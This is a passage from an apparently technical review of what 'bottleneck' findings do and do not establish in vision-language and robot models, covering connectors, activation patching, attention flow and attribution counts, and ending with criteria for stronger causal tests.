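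A low overlap shows that the connector changed which images are nearest to each other, but it may not have lost any information. Suppose three images have the vectors $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, so the first image's nearest neighbour is the second. If the connector multiplies the first coordinate by 10, the first image's nearest neighbour becomes the third, and its overlap at $k = 1$ is zero. Dividing the first coordinate by 10 would recover the original vectors exactly.

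Li and colleagues therefore also checked whether the rearranged vectors worked less well for a task. They used photographs of 200 bird species and measured how often a photograph's five nearest neighbours included another of the same species.

| Model | Before the connector | After the connector |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Idefics2 | 30.8% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.7% | 26.4% |

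The scores of LLaVA and Idefics2 fell by about a fifth. (The paper's text gives a drop of 41.4% for LLaVA, which doesn't match its table.) The score of Qwen2.5-VL, whose neighbours had been rearranged the most, more than doubled. Li and colleagues suggest that it improved because its developers continued to train the vision encoder along with the rest of the model, while LLaVA's encoder stayed frozen. Whatever the reason, neighbour overlap alone can't distinguish a harmful change from a useful one.

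### Reconstructing the original patches

The second test is closer to a measurement of information loss. For each model, Li and colleagues trained a separate network $f$ to predict the encoder's patch vectors from the connector's output. If $v_p$ is the original vector of patch $p$ and $C(v)$ is the connector's output for the whole image, the loss at that patch is

$$\mathcal{L}_p = \left\lVert v_p - f\big(C(v)\big)_p \right\rVert^2$$

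They gave $f$ more parameters than the connector so that $f$ itself wouldn't become a bottleneck. On test images from the COCO collection of everyday scenes, the average error was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL.

Before training, they had rescaled the vectors using their mean and standard deviation. If the reported error is an average over coordinates, as a label in the paper's appendix suggests, a network that always predicted the average vector would score about 1. The reconstruction network for Qwen2.5-VL would then have learned nothing useful, which fits its identical error of 1.069 on all five datasets. But the model's connector can't have removed all the information, because its output was better than its input for retrieving birds.

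The measured error also depends on the choice of reconstruction network. For LLaVA, an MLP with 27 million parameters had an error of 0.050 on one dataset, while a transformer with 40 million had an error of 0.237. Li and colleagues used an MLP for LLaVA and transformers for the other two models, so part of the difference between models may come from the reconstruction networks. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish information lost in the connector from a failure of the reconstruction network to learn.

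Comparisons within one model partly avoid this problem. Li and colleagues used photographs taken by blind and partially sighted people, with questions about them and masks showing which region contains the answer. LLaVA's answers were less accurate when the error was higher in the relevant patches, but slightly more accurate when it was higher elsewhere. Idefics2's answers were worse when the error was higher anywhere in the picture, and Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relation. When asked "What is the fifth number?" about a photograph of a row of numbers, LLaVA answered "18" instead of "8", and patches covering the 8 were among the ten with the highest error.

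Captions showed a similar pattern. Li and colleagues scored them by their similarity to human captions and compared the quarter of images with the highest reconstruction error to the quarter with the lowest. LLaVA scored 74 on the high-error images and 87 on the low-error images, while Idefics2 scored 41 and 66. Across individual images, the correlation between reconstruction error and caption score was weak, at −0.08 for LLaVA and −0.21 for Idefics2.

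This study counted information as lost if a trained decoder could no longer recover it, so it measured a form of usable information. Its main controls were the oversized decoder and the comparison between relevant and irrelevant patches. It didn't include an intervention. Small print may be hard to reconstruct and also hard for the language model to read, so reconstruction loss and wrong answers could correlate even if the connector didn't cause the errors. A stronger test would restore the lost detail in one patch and check whether the answer improves.

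### How much the connector's training matters

If the connector is a delicate translation between images and language, training it carefully should matter. Developers usually train the connector alone on 558,000 captioned images first, then train it together with the language model on about 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (Gröger, Ouerghemi et al., 2026) tests how much the first stage contributes.

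With a language model of 1.4 billion parameters, skipping the first stage gave an average score of 30.9 on 16 benchmarks, and completing it gave 38.2. Using only 10% of the captioned images gave 37.1, or 85% of the gain. Gröger and colleagues also trained two connectors from the same random weights on different image collections, then averaged their weights. The averaged connector scored higher than either original.

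They then replaced the first stage with a formula called PORTAL, which needs no captions. It looks at the vision encoder's outputs and the language model's word vectors separately and finds the directions in which each set varies most. The connector's first matrix matches these directions in order of size:

$$W = V_{\text{text}} \, \operatorname{diag}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{text}}}{\sigma_{\text{image}}}\right) V_{\text{image}}^\top$$

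The columns of $V_{\text{image}}$ and $V_{\text{text}}$ are the 512 main directions of the image vectors and the word vectors, and each $\sigma$ holds the spread along those directions. A bias term aligns the averages. The formula gives image vectors the overall statistics of word vectors, but it has no information about which image goes with which word. The second stage of training was the same for every model below.

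| Language model and vision encoder | First stage trained on captions | PORTAL | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, CLIP | 48.0 | 47.4 | 44.9 |
| Vicuna 7B, SigLIP | 49.0 | 48.7 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CLIP | 50.8 | 52.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, CLIP | 52.6 | 51.7 | 48.6 |

The random start is the important control because it shows how much the second stage can achieve without the first. With Llama, the random start reaches almost the same score, so that row provides little evidence about PORTAL. With SigLIP, it scores much lower, and PORTAL recovers nearly all of the difference.

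Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with a connector that has 19 times as many parameters and also shortens the sequence of image tokens. PORTAL scored 42.93 and the usual training scored 42.98. The pattern holds at that size, but since both scores are for the large connector, they don't show whether a larger connector works better than a small one.

This study shows that many different connectors can serve as a starting point, as long as the language model and connector train together afterwards. That makes it less likely that a rearrangement like the one Li and colleagues found is harmful in itself, but it doesn't rule out a loss of fine detail. For Qwen 2.5 7B, PORTAL scored 18.9 on questions about scanned documents, compared with 23.0 for the usual training, although across all seven pairs of models it did slightly better on tasks that involve reading text. The vision encoder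 stayed frozen throughout, so no connector could have restored anything the encoder had already discarded. The study didn't measure capacity, information loss or causal concentration.

### Facts that arrive but don't combine

In *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) place the difficulty inside the language model. They gave simple logic puzzles to four models that accept text, images and sound. For example, a model might be given the fact "Bob is curious" and the rule that curious people are purple, then have to choose which of four statements follows. The rules were always written, but the facts could appear as a sentence, synthetic speech or a plain diagram linking "Bob" to "curious". Each condition had 1,000 puzzles, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

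In the most demanding condition, the answer required three facts, and the model received one as text, one as speech and one as a diagram. Average accuracy was 52.0%, compared with 94.6% when all three facts came as text, 82.4% as speech and 73.2% as diagrams. Poor diagram reading alone would not explain this result, because it should leave accuracy on the mixed puzzles between the best and worst of the single-form figures. Models differed widely, however, and Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal scored 79.1% on the mixed puzzles and 80.0% on diagrams alone.

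Adding other forms of input could also help. When each form contained a different fact that was enough on its own, accuracy rose to 98.7%. When only one form contained the decisive fact and the others irrelevant facts, accuracy was 70.3%, compared with 94.5% when all the facts were in text.

Two controls indicate that the connector was not the bottleneck, because the information reached the language model in usable form. When Wang and colleagues asked only for the facts, three of the models identified them almost perfectly. The same models also did much better on the puzzles when a first prompt asked them to extract all the facts and a second asked them to reason. The two-step prompt also turns every fact into text before the reasoning starts, so it partly replaces the multimodal puzzle with the text version that models already handle well.

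Wang and colleagues also intervened on attention by dividing the attention scores in selected layers by a "temperature" before the softmax. A higher temperature spreads attention more evenly. For example, with scores of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12 at the normal temperature of 1, and 0.75 and 0.25 at 1.8. Raising the temperature in the first four layers improved accuracy, while changing it in the middle or late layers had little effect.

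The two "bottlenecks", combining recognition with reasoning and merging different kinds of input, are steps where performance drops, not measurements of capacity or information loss. The temperature experiment, which used the later layers as a control, is evidence that causal influence is concentrated in early attention. Because the diagrams were deliberately easy to read, the study provides little evidence about small details such as the misread 8.

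### Following visual information through the layers

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, tried to measure how the contributions of image and text change from layer to layer. They studied two 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA on six kinds of question about photographs. At each layer they averaged the vectors at the image positions into $V$ and those at the question positions into $L$, then divided the mutual information between these two averages and a target $Y$ into four parts:

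$$I(V, L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S$$

$R$ is redundant information, which either average provides. $U_V$ is available only from the image positions and $U_L$ only from the question positions. $S$ is synergy, which requires both. If the answer were the XOR of one bit from each side, neither side alone would provide any information about it, and all the information would be synergy.

The vectors are too long for a direct calculation. Wu and colleagues kept the main directions of variation, used a trained invertible network to make the distribution more like a Gaussian, and applied a formula for Gaussian variables. In the older LLaVA, the vision-only part was highest in the first two layers and then shrank. The language-only part rose steeply from about layer 19. At the last layer, the averages over the six tasks were:

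| Component | Estimated bits | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Language only | 18.05 | 81% |
| Redundant | 1.55 | 7% |
| Vision only | 1.40 | 6% |
| Synergy | 1.28 | 6% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the model translates visual information into language early on and then reasons mostly in language. But "language only" means information found only at the question positions, and some of it may have come from the image, because attention can copy it there. The model may therefore have used the image even if the vision-only share at the last layer is small. They also report that synergy stays below 2%, but it is about 6% according to their figures.

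The values in bits aren't literal amounts of information. If $Y$ were one of a fixed set of answers, 22 bits of information would require at least 4 million possible answers. Elsewhere, the paper defines $Y$ as the logit of the correct answer, which is continuous and has no such limit. Wu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute values and put more weight on the ranking of the components.

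Even the order may be unreliable for synergy. Before the first layer, the question positions contain no information about the image. Answering "Is the bus red or blue?" at that point depends on combining the question with the image, so synergy should be large. The estimated synergy stays below 15% of the total in every layer, which suggests that averaging over positions and using the Gaussian formula miss much of it.

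As a causal control, Wu and colleagues blocked attention from the question positions to the image positions in all 32 layers of the newer LLaVA. They predicted that vision-only information, synergy and the total would all rise, because visual information would be stuck at the image positions and the model would have to compensate. All three rose for questions about spatial relations (by 18%, 26% and 9%) and for questions that involve logic, but at least one prediction failed in each of the other four tasks. For the spatial questions, language-only information also rose, by 8%, though one would expect it to fall if the blocked route normally delivers visual information to the question positions. Wu and colleagues attribute the rise to compensation in later layers, but didn't test this separately.

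The study used a limited estimator to measure where information specific to one group of positions is lost. It supports the view that early attention inside the language model is an important handover point, but the intervention's mixed results leave the details uncertain.

### From a vision-language model to a robot arm

Vision-language-action models control robots. Their backbone, a vision-language model, processes camera images and an instruction such as "Pick up the apple". A smaller action module then turns random noise into a sequence of arm movements, using information from the backbone. In three open models, MolmoBot, MolmoAct2 and π0.5, the action module receives information from every layer of the backbone. MolmoBot has 36 of these connections.

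*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses activation patching to find which connections matter. The researchers photographed 13 pairs of household objects, each in two layouts with left and right exchanged. They ran the model on one combination of scene and instruction, then replaced the values passed through selected connections with those from another run. The backbone's computation stayed the same, and both runs started from the same random noise, so any difference in movement came from the patch.

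To score the result, they calculated the arm's path from the model's commands. Let $\tau_{\text{o}}$ be the original path, $\tau_{\text{patch}}$ the path after patching, and $\tau_{\text{ref}}$ the path when the instruction asks for the other object in the same scene. The trajectory shift is

$$E = \frac{\left\langle \tau_{\text{patch}} - \tau_{\text{o}},\ \tau_{\text{ref}} - \tau_{\text{o}} \right\rangle}{\left\lVert \tau_{\text{ref}} - \tau_{\text{o}} \right\rVert^2}$$

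$E$ is 0 if the patch doesn't move the arm towards the other object and 1 if the patch moves it all the way there. For a single point on the path, suppose the other object is 10 cm to the right and the patch moves the arm 5 cm to the right and 3 cm up. Then $E = (5 \times 10 + 3 \times 0)/10^2 = 0.5$. The upward movement doesn't affect $E$, so the researchers also measured the total displacement in any direction and found peaks at the same connections.

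| Model | Best single connection | Best three adjacent connections |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | Over 50% (layer 24) | Nearly 70% (layers 23–25) |
| π0.5 | Over 35% | Over 70% |
| MolmoAct2 | Nearly 30% | Over 40% |

Most other connections had little effect on their own. This causal concentration is strongest in MolmoBot for a single layer. For three layers, π0.5 is at least as concentrated, while more than half of the shift in MolmoAct2 remains unaccounted for. The researchers also patched every connection except the strongest ones. This moved the arm much less than patching all of them, but still appreciably, so the weaker connections also carry some of the information.

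### What the connections deliver

The design also shows what kind of information the patched connections carry. Suppose the original scene has an apple on the left and a banana on the right, and the instruction asks for the apple. The table shows where the arm should go if those connections carry the target's location, the requested object's identity, or the scene's layout.

| Run that supplies the patch | Location | Identity | Layout |
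|---|---|---|---|
| Same scene, asks for the banana | Right | Right | Left |
| Objects exchanged, asks for the apple | Right | Left | Right |
| Objects exchanged, asks for the banana | Left | Right | Right |

The concentration figures above are averages over the first two rows. In the third row, $E$ was never more than 0.022 in either direction for any connection or group of three in any model. Only the location column predicts this pattern.

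Another explanation is that the connections carry both identity and layout, and the action module combines them. In that case, exchanging both would also leave the arm on the left. To test this, the researchers patched smaller groups of tokens inside the backbone, such as only the image tokens or only the word for the object. At the layers that matter, these patches had almost no effect in the third row ($E$ of at most 0.05), while effects in the other two rows reached 0.42 to 0.88. The backbone therefore seems to compute the location before the action module reads it.

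The same method shows how the backbone assembles the location. In early layers, the image tokens carry the layout and the word for the object carries its identity. In later layers, the location appears at text positions, including some with no obvious connection to the object. At layer 18 of MolmoAct2, patching four text tokens gave 89% of the effect of patching all the text tokens. The four were the object's name, the full stop after the instruction, the "The" that follows the full stop, and a "the" later in the prompt. π0.5 also stores the location at image positions, which is possible because its image tokens, unlike those in the other two models, can attend to the instruction.

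All these experiments used the first moment of an episode, before the arm had moved, and only two possible locations. Grasping or placing an object might depend on other connections.

### Robots with fewer connections

The researchers then trained versions of MolmoBot that kept only one or three connections and tested each on 3,000 simulated episodes, divided equally among three tasks.

| Connections kept | Training | Average success |
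|---|---|---|
| All 36 | Released model | 46.9% |
| Layers 23–25 | Trained this way from the start | 46.7% |
| Layer 24 | Trained this way from the start | 45.6% |
| Layers 23–25 | Released model, fine-tuned | 45.1% |
| Layer 24 | Released model, fine-tuned | 44.5% |
| Layer 12 | Released model, fine-tuned | 17.8% |

Each of the first five figures has a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. Keeping layers 23–25 also reduced computation by a third, partly because the backbone can stop after layer 25.

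Layer 12 is the control, which tests whether any single connection would be enough after retraining. With the same 50,000 steps of fine-tuning, it did far worse than layer 24, so the patching results had identified a useful layer. But layer 12 is only a third of the way through the backbone, where the location may not be available yet, and the comparison doesn't show that layer 24 is better than nearby layers such as 20 or 28. A model trained from the start with only the layer 12 connection might also have learned to work out the location earlier in the backbone, but the paper gives no result for such a model.

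A retrained MolmoBot can do these tasks with 3 of its 36 connections, so it doesn't need the capacity of all 36. How much the original model relied on the other 33 is a separate question. Because the episodes cover whole tasks, they also partly address the concern that patching covered only the first moment.

The researchers tested the restriction on a real robot using π0.5. A version whose action module could read only layers 14–16 of 18 succeeded in 67 of 100 trials, compared with 64 for the ordinary version. With so few trials, the true difference could plausibly be anything from about 10 points worse to 16 points better. The restricted version did worse at putting a marker in a mug (10 successes out of 20, compared with 15) and better at putting a mug in a bin (8 out of 10, compared with 3). For reasons the researchers don't know, it also finished its successful trials faster, averaging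 26.5 seconds rather than 34.9, although it used only 5% less computation.

### Whether the instruction affects the movement

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) also studied π0.5, along with Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of simulated tasks and changed the instruction in five ways. They replaced words with synonyms, used more general terms ("fruit" for "apple"), reversed directions such as "left" and "right", named an object that wasn't in the scene, or deleted the instruction. They then patched activations inside the action module, just after each attention step.

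Reversing a direction had the largest estimated effect in the early layers of both models. Naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect. Although it made the task impossible, in GR00T it changed the estimates about as much as using a synonym did. These results suggest that the models use some parts of the instruction much more than others.

The study can't show whether the models use those parts correctly. Wulff and Cangelosi scored every output by its distance from the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from "left" to "right", a model that correctly goes right and a model that goes somewhere random both move away from the demonstration. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting the robot complete the altered tasks. The measure $E$ avoids the problem because it compares the patched movement with the one the model makes when the other object is the target.

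The two studies also point to somewhat different layers of π0.5. The patched connections mattered most around layers 14–16, while Wulff and Cangelosi found effects both in the earliest layers and after layer 12. These results don't necessarily conflict, because one study replaced what the action module received from the backbone, and the other replaced what the module computed after receiving it. A change to the module's computation in layer 1 can affect every later layer. The studies also used different fine-tuned versions of π0.5, different tasks and different measures of the output.

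The scoring method is another reason for caution. Wulff and Cangelosi used attribution patching, the gradient estimate described earlier, for all layers, then checked a selection with exact activation patching. For GR00T the two methods agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.95. For π0.5 the correlation was 0.09, no better than chance. At four layers, the estimated effect of a reversed direction was close to zero, while exact patching found a strong effect. This could be the saturation problem from the earlier toy example. The layer-by-layer results for GR00T are therefore much more reliable than those for π0.5.

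Bottleneck here again mainly means causal concentration, with synonyms as a mild control and exact patching as a check on the estimates. In GR00T, the study also found that a reversed direction had a large effect but barely changed which examples had similar activations. The connector of Qwen2.5-VL rearranged almost all of its neighbours, yet the bird test showed no sign of harm. How much a representation changes at an interface is therefore a poor guide to how much the change matters.

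## What a bottleneck finding does and does not establish

A typical bottleneck study measures something at one place in a model, such as the accuracy of a probe or the effect of a patch. It then draws a conclusion about the whole computation, for example that the model has lost some information or that everything it needs passes through a narrow channel. That conclusion depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail even in a network with only a few parts.

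### Information can take another route

Suppose a two-layer transformer reads the Dallas prompt. S is the embedding of "Dallas". After the first layer, A is the vector at the final word, "is", and B is the vector at "Dallas". After the second layer, T is the vector at "is", and the model computes its answer from T.

```
       0.4          0.7
  S ────────► A ────────► T
  │                       ▲
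  │    0.9          0.3   │
  └────────► B ───────────┘
```

If the first layer's heads don't copy Dallas to "is", a probe on A will find nothing about the city. The model can still answer correctly, because the residual stream keeps the city at B and a second-layer head can copy it from there.

Information lost at a place is lost to the output only if that place is a cut, meaning that every path from S to T passes through it. A and B together form a cut, but neither does alone. By the data-processing inequality, T can therefore contain no more information about the city than A and B jointly contain, but it can contain more than A alone does. In a real transformer, the vectors at all token positions after a given layer form a cut, while the vector at one position usually doesn't.

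In the models that Li and colleagues tested, the language model receives image information only through the connector. If the connector actually destroys some of that information, the language model can't recover it unless the question also contains it. In MolmoBot, information can bypass the layer-24 connection through the 35 other connections from the backbone to the action module.

### A decoder can miss information that is there

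Suppose a layer stores two random bits, $p$ and $q$, and we want to know whether it contains $y = p \text{ XOR } q$. The layer determines $y$ completely. But the best linear probe, trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, gives both answers a probability of one half on every input, so it extracts 0 bits. A network with two hidden neurons extracts the full bit:

$$y = \operatorname{ReLU}(p+q) - 2\operatorname{ReLU}(p+q-1)$$

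The model's next MLP could do the same calculation, so the failed linear probe doesn't show that the model can't use the bit.

A bigger decoder can represent more functions, but training may not find the right one. When Li and colleagues replaced their 27-million-parameter decoder for LLaVA with a deeper one of 39 million, the reconstruction error rose from 0.050 to 0.064 on one set of photographs. They also matched each image's average vector before and after the connector using only a rotation. LLaVA had the smallest error of the three models with the trained decoders, but the largest with the rotation, at 16.6 compared with 4.9 for Idefics2 and 4.4 for Qwen2.5-VL. This reversal is a good reason not to rank connectors by a single decoder's error, although differences in the scale of the vectors may explain some of it.

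### Copies can hide a channel

Now suppose that A and B each hold a copy of the same bit and the output is A OR B. Changing one copy from 1 to 0 leaves the output at 1, as with the two redundant routes to "Austin" discussed earlier, so a search that changes one place at a time finds no channel. Changing one copy from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1, so the same search finds two channels. Each copy's average effect over both directions is 0.5, the same as in a network that outputs the average of A and B, where changing either copy always moves the output by 0.5.

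*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* averages its robot experiments over both directions, so the shift of just over 50% from MolmoBot's layer 24 doesn't by itself distinguish these cases. In π0.5, patching three adjacent connections together moved the arm about twice as far as patching the best single one, so testing connections one at a time would have made the channel look much weaker than it is.

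### Patching only finds what differs between the runs

Suppose a robot's action module has one channel for the target's location and another for how hard to grip. We compare a run with an egg on the left to a run with an egg on the right. The grip channel has the same value in both runs, so patching it has no effect, and the location channel looks like the only one that matters. If we instead compare an egg and a hammer in the same place, patching the grip channel produces the whole effect and patching the location channel produces none. Each comparison identifies one narrow channel and misses the other.

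In MolmoAct2, the effect of patching also depends on how the two runs differ. Patching early-layer activations at the object word redirected the arm when the runs asked for different objects, but had little effect when they asked for the same object in a different place. The connections to the action module are a bottleneck for choosing between two locations at the start of an episode, but this result doesn't show whether they are also a bottleneck for force or timing.

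The restricted robots' success at whole tasks doesn't settle this, because the researchers had trained or fine-tuned them with the restriction in place.

### A retrained model may use a different route

Suppose A and B both hold the bit, but the original model reads only B. If we delete B and retrain the readout, it will learn to read A, and the new model will be right every time. This shows that A is enough to recover the bit, but not that the original model relied on A.

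The restricted MolmoBot therefore shows that 3 of the 36 connections can be enough. This may be all that matters to an engineer, since the restricted model produces a sequence of movements in 209 milliseconds instead of 311 on one H100 processing 64 requests at once. To learn what the original model relies on, researchers have to intervene on its original weights.

### Attention flow doesn't measure capacity

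Some attribution methods use the mathematics of cuts directly, and it is tempting to read their results as measurements of a channel. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, treat attention as a flow network. Each edge from $u$ to $v$ has a capacity $c_{uv}$, and a flow assigns it an amount $f_{uv}$. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) gives the two conditions that a flow must meet, which in simpler notation are

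$$f_{uv} \le c_{uv}, \qquad \sum_u f_{uv} = \sum_w f_{vw}$$

The attention flow between a token and a later vector is the largest total flow that meets two conditions. No edge carries more than its capacity, and the flow into each node equals the flow out of it, except at the source and the destination.

Abnar and Zuidema average a layer's attention weights over its heads to get $W$, then mix in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual stream, which makes the capacities $0.5W + 0.5I$. In the four-node example, suppose that in the first layer "is" gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.8, and "Dallas" gives itself 0.8. The capacities are then 0.4 for S→A and 0.9 for S→B. If in the second layer "is" gives itself 0.4 and "Dallas" 0.6, the capacities are 0.7 for A→T and 0.3 for B→T.

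A path can carry no more than its smallest capacity, so at most 0.4 can go through A and 0.3 through B, for a total of 0.7. A standard theorem says that this maximum always equals the capacity of the smallest cut:

| Edges in the cut | Total capacity |
|---|---|
| S→A and S→B | 1.3 |
| A→T and B→T | 1.0 |
| S→B and A→T | 1.6 |
| S→A and B→T | 0.7 |

Attention rollout, which multiplies along each path instead, gives $0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.55$.

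An attention weight is a share in a weighted average on one prompt, not an amount of information. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information a channel can carry over all possible input distributions, $\max_{p(x)} I(X;Z)$. Suppose a head reads a value of +1 for Texas and −1 for California. With an attention weight of 0.01, it writes +0.01 or −0.01. In a model without noise, these outputs are still distinguishable, so the full bit gets through. If the value is the same for every state, even a weight of 0.9 transmits no information about the state.

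Information also doesn't meet the second condition. A flow has to divide at a fork, but S can pass a complete copy of the city to both A and B. Cuts do limit information when each connection can carry only a limited number of bits, as with the noisy attention heads in Murphy's vision transformers.

Attention flow can be useful for ranking words. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether a sentence's next verb should be singular or plural, then blanked out each word in turn to measure its importance. On 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation with these measurements was 0.70 for attention flow in the last layer, 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention weights. When they used gradients instead to measure importance in a sentiment classifier, no method's correlation exceeded 0.14. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because attention weights give a simplified picture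 of how information moves.

### Generalized Attention Flow

A maximum flow may also not be unique. Suppose two tokens each have an edge of capacity 1 into the same node, whose only outgoing edge also has a capacity of 1. The maximum flow is 1, but the first token could supply any share of it, from none to all. Its attribution score then depends on which solution the algorithm returns. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, found that scores differed in this way for every sentence they tried.

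Their remedy is to maximise

$$|f| + \mu \sum_e \left[ \log f_e + \log(c_e - f_e) \right]$$

where $|f|$ is the total flow, the sum runs over the edges, and $\mu$ is a small positive number. The logarithms fall towards minus infinity as an edge becomes empty or full, which leaves exactly one best solution. In the example, each token gets just under 0.5.

They also replace the attention weights with their gradients, or with the product of weight and gradient, and set negative values to zero. To compare 14 attribution methods, they masked the highest-scoring words in a text and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. On IMDB film reviews, the average drop was 0.498 with the product, 0.371 with the best existing method, and 0.313 with attention weights alone, the smallest drop of any method. The product also did best on three of the other four datasets, but not on Yelp reviews.

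Azarkhalili and Libbrecht prove that their scores are Shapley values for the flow through the graph, not for the classifier's output. They solve for the flow once and define the worth of a group of tokens as the sum of its members' flows in that solution. Removing one token doesn't change another's flow under this definition, so each token's Shapley value is its own flow. The scores add up to the total flow, but they needn't match how the classifier's output would change if someone removed a word. The new capacities also aren't measured in bits, because they depend on gradients, which double if the classifier's output doubles.

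### What 53 components can carry

An attribution result from September 2026 looks much more like a bottleneck. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reports that a median of 53 components, out of 46,080, carry 90% of a prediction in its main model, which has the same architecture as GPT-2 small. A component is either one MLP neuron or one of the 64 channels in an attention head. Oskin calculates each component's direct contribution to the logit of the predicted token, ranks the components, and counts how many it takes to reach 90% of the net total. The median covers 115 predictions that the model gave a probability of at least 30%.

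The number of components needed to reach 90% depends heavily on whether the total is net. Suppose two components contribute +5 and +4, another 1,000 contribute +0.1 each, and 990 contribute −0.1 each. The net total is $9 + 100 - 99 = 10$, so the top two components reach 90% of it. Reaching 90% of the positive contributions takes 893 components, and reaching 90% of the total absolute size takes 1,784. For Oskin's model, the median counts are 53 for the net total, 11,974 for the positive contributions and 23,971 for the total absolute size. "Carrying 90%" therefore means that the top 53 scores add up to 90% of the net total. The other components contribute far more in total, but most of it cancels.

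Oskin argues that the net total is the right reference because the remaining activity mostly maintains the residual stream instead of choosing the token. As evidence, Oskin reports that a fixed linear function of a layer's input accounts for 74% of what the layer adds. This figure is a ratio of lengths, and squaring it, as is usual for explained variance, gives about 55%. Replacing one layer's output with that of the linear function left the predicted token unchanged in a median of 92% of cases.

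The count also depends on the unit and the training run. Counting whole heads instead of channels lowers it to 24. Across training runs that differed only in their random starting point and data order, the count ranged from 45 to 107. In the worst of the runs that failed to train properly, a single component was enough, so a low count does not show that a model works well.

Interventions provide better evidence of concentration. Oskin removed the highest-ranked components until the prediction changed, which took a median of 13. Removing the same number of components at random rarely changed it. But for 27% of predictions, no group of top-ranked components changed the answer when removed. When removal did lower the logit, the drop was only about half of what the scores predicted, because of self-repair.

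In the opposite test, Oskin searched for a small set of components that could produce the predicted token with every other component at that position set to zero. The search succeeded on 115 of 150 predictions, with a median of eight components. On another 12%, the token's embedding was enough without any components, so Oskin excluded those predictions. Eight random components never worked, and the eight with the highest scores worked only 7% of the time.

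These eight components are still not a bottleneck in the original model. When Oskin started the search from a random set instead, a fifth of the resulting sets shared no components with the first one. If two separate sets can each produce the answer, neither is the only route, just as neither copy is in the OR example. The model also ran normally on the rest of the prompt, so an attention channel among the eight could bring in a result that the model had computed at an earlier position, using many components that the search didn't count.

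Oskin traced part of this wider computation by following each neuron's inputs backward, and reached a median of 736 components, or 1.6% of the model. The trace identifies attention channels but doesn't follow them to other positions, so it also leaves out any computation done there.

The choice of zero as the replacement value also matters. When Oskin kept only the components identified by the ranking, the prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with the other components set to zero, 5% with them set to average values, and 3% with them set to values from another input. Setting the other components to zero also removes those that oppose the answer, which makes the answer easier to produce. The sets found by search held up better in a different check, in which the linear function replaced the other components. A similar search then needed a median of 18 components, compared with 16 when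 zeros were used.

The method also gave small component counts in 12 models from other developers, ranging from 31 in the 125-million-parameter OPT to 330 in the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. The searched sets had between 2 and 16 components. In each model, at least 79% of the components in these sets appeared in only one set, so different predictions mostly don't share a narrow channel.

The paper supports a limited form of causal concentration, in which changing a few components often changes the answer for one confident prediction at one position. It provides no evidence of a capacity limit, because it doesn't measure how much more those components could carry. It also doesn't show information loss, because it doesn't test whether later layers lack information that earlier layers had. Oskin also rejects maximum flow for this kind of analysis. Contributions to a logit can be negative, but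 capacities can't, and maximum flow measures how much could pass along a route instead of how much arrives.

### Tests that would justify the strong claim

The strong claim is that some information reaches the output only through one place in the model, and that a limit there restricts what the model can do. Showing this for the original model takes a combination of tests.

Researchers have to identify a cut, either from the architecture or by blocking every other route. They then have to run two tests on the original weights. Patching the proposed channel alone should change the output as much as changing the input does, and patching everything else in the cut should not change the output. Both results have to hold in both directions, because OR-like redundancy can hide an effect in one direction. The pairs of inputs also have to vary everything the claim covers. For a robot, this would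 include force and timing, tested throughout the task.

A claim of information loss needs further evidence. Several kinds of decoder should recover the information just before the interface and fail just after it, even with plenty of training data. Restoring the missing information after the interface should then improve the model's answer, while an equally large but irrelevant change should not. A claim of a capacity limit needs a channel whose limit can be measured in bits. Widening that channel should improve performance, while widening other parts of the model by the same amount should not.

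MolmoBot's layers 23–25 pass only some of these tests, because patching the remaining connections also moved the arm. The evidence therefore indicates that the information used to choose between two locations passes mostly, but not only, through these layers. Li and colleagues have a genuine cut, but didn't restore the missing detail. Murphy's models have both a cut and a limit in bits, and their accuracy rises as the limit loosens, but they were trained under that limit from the start.
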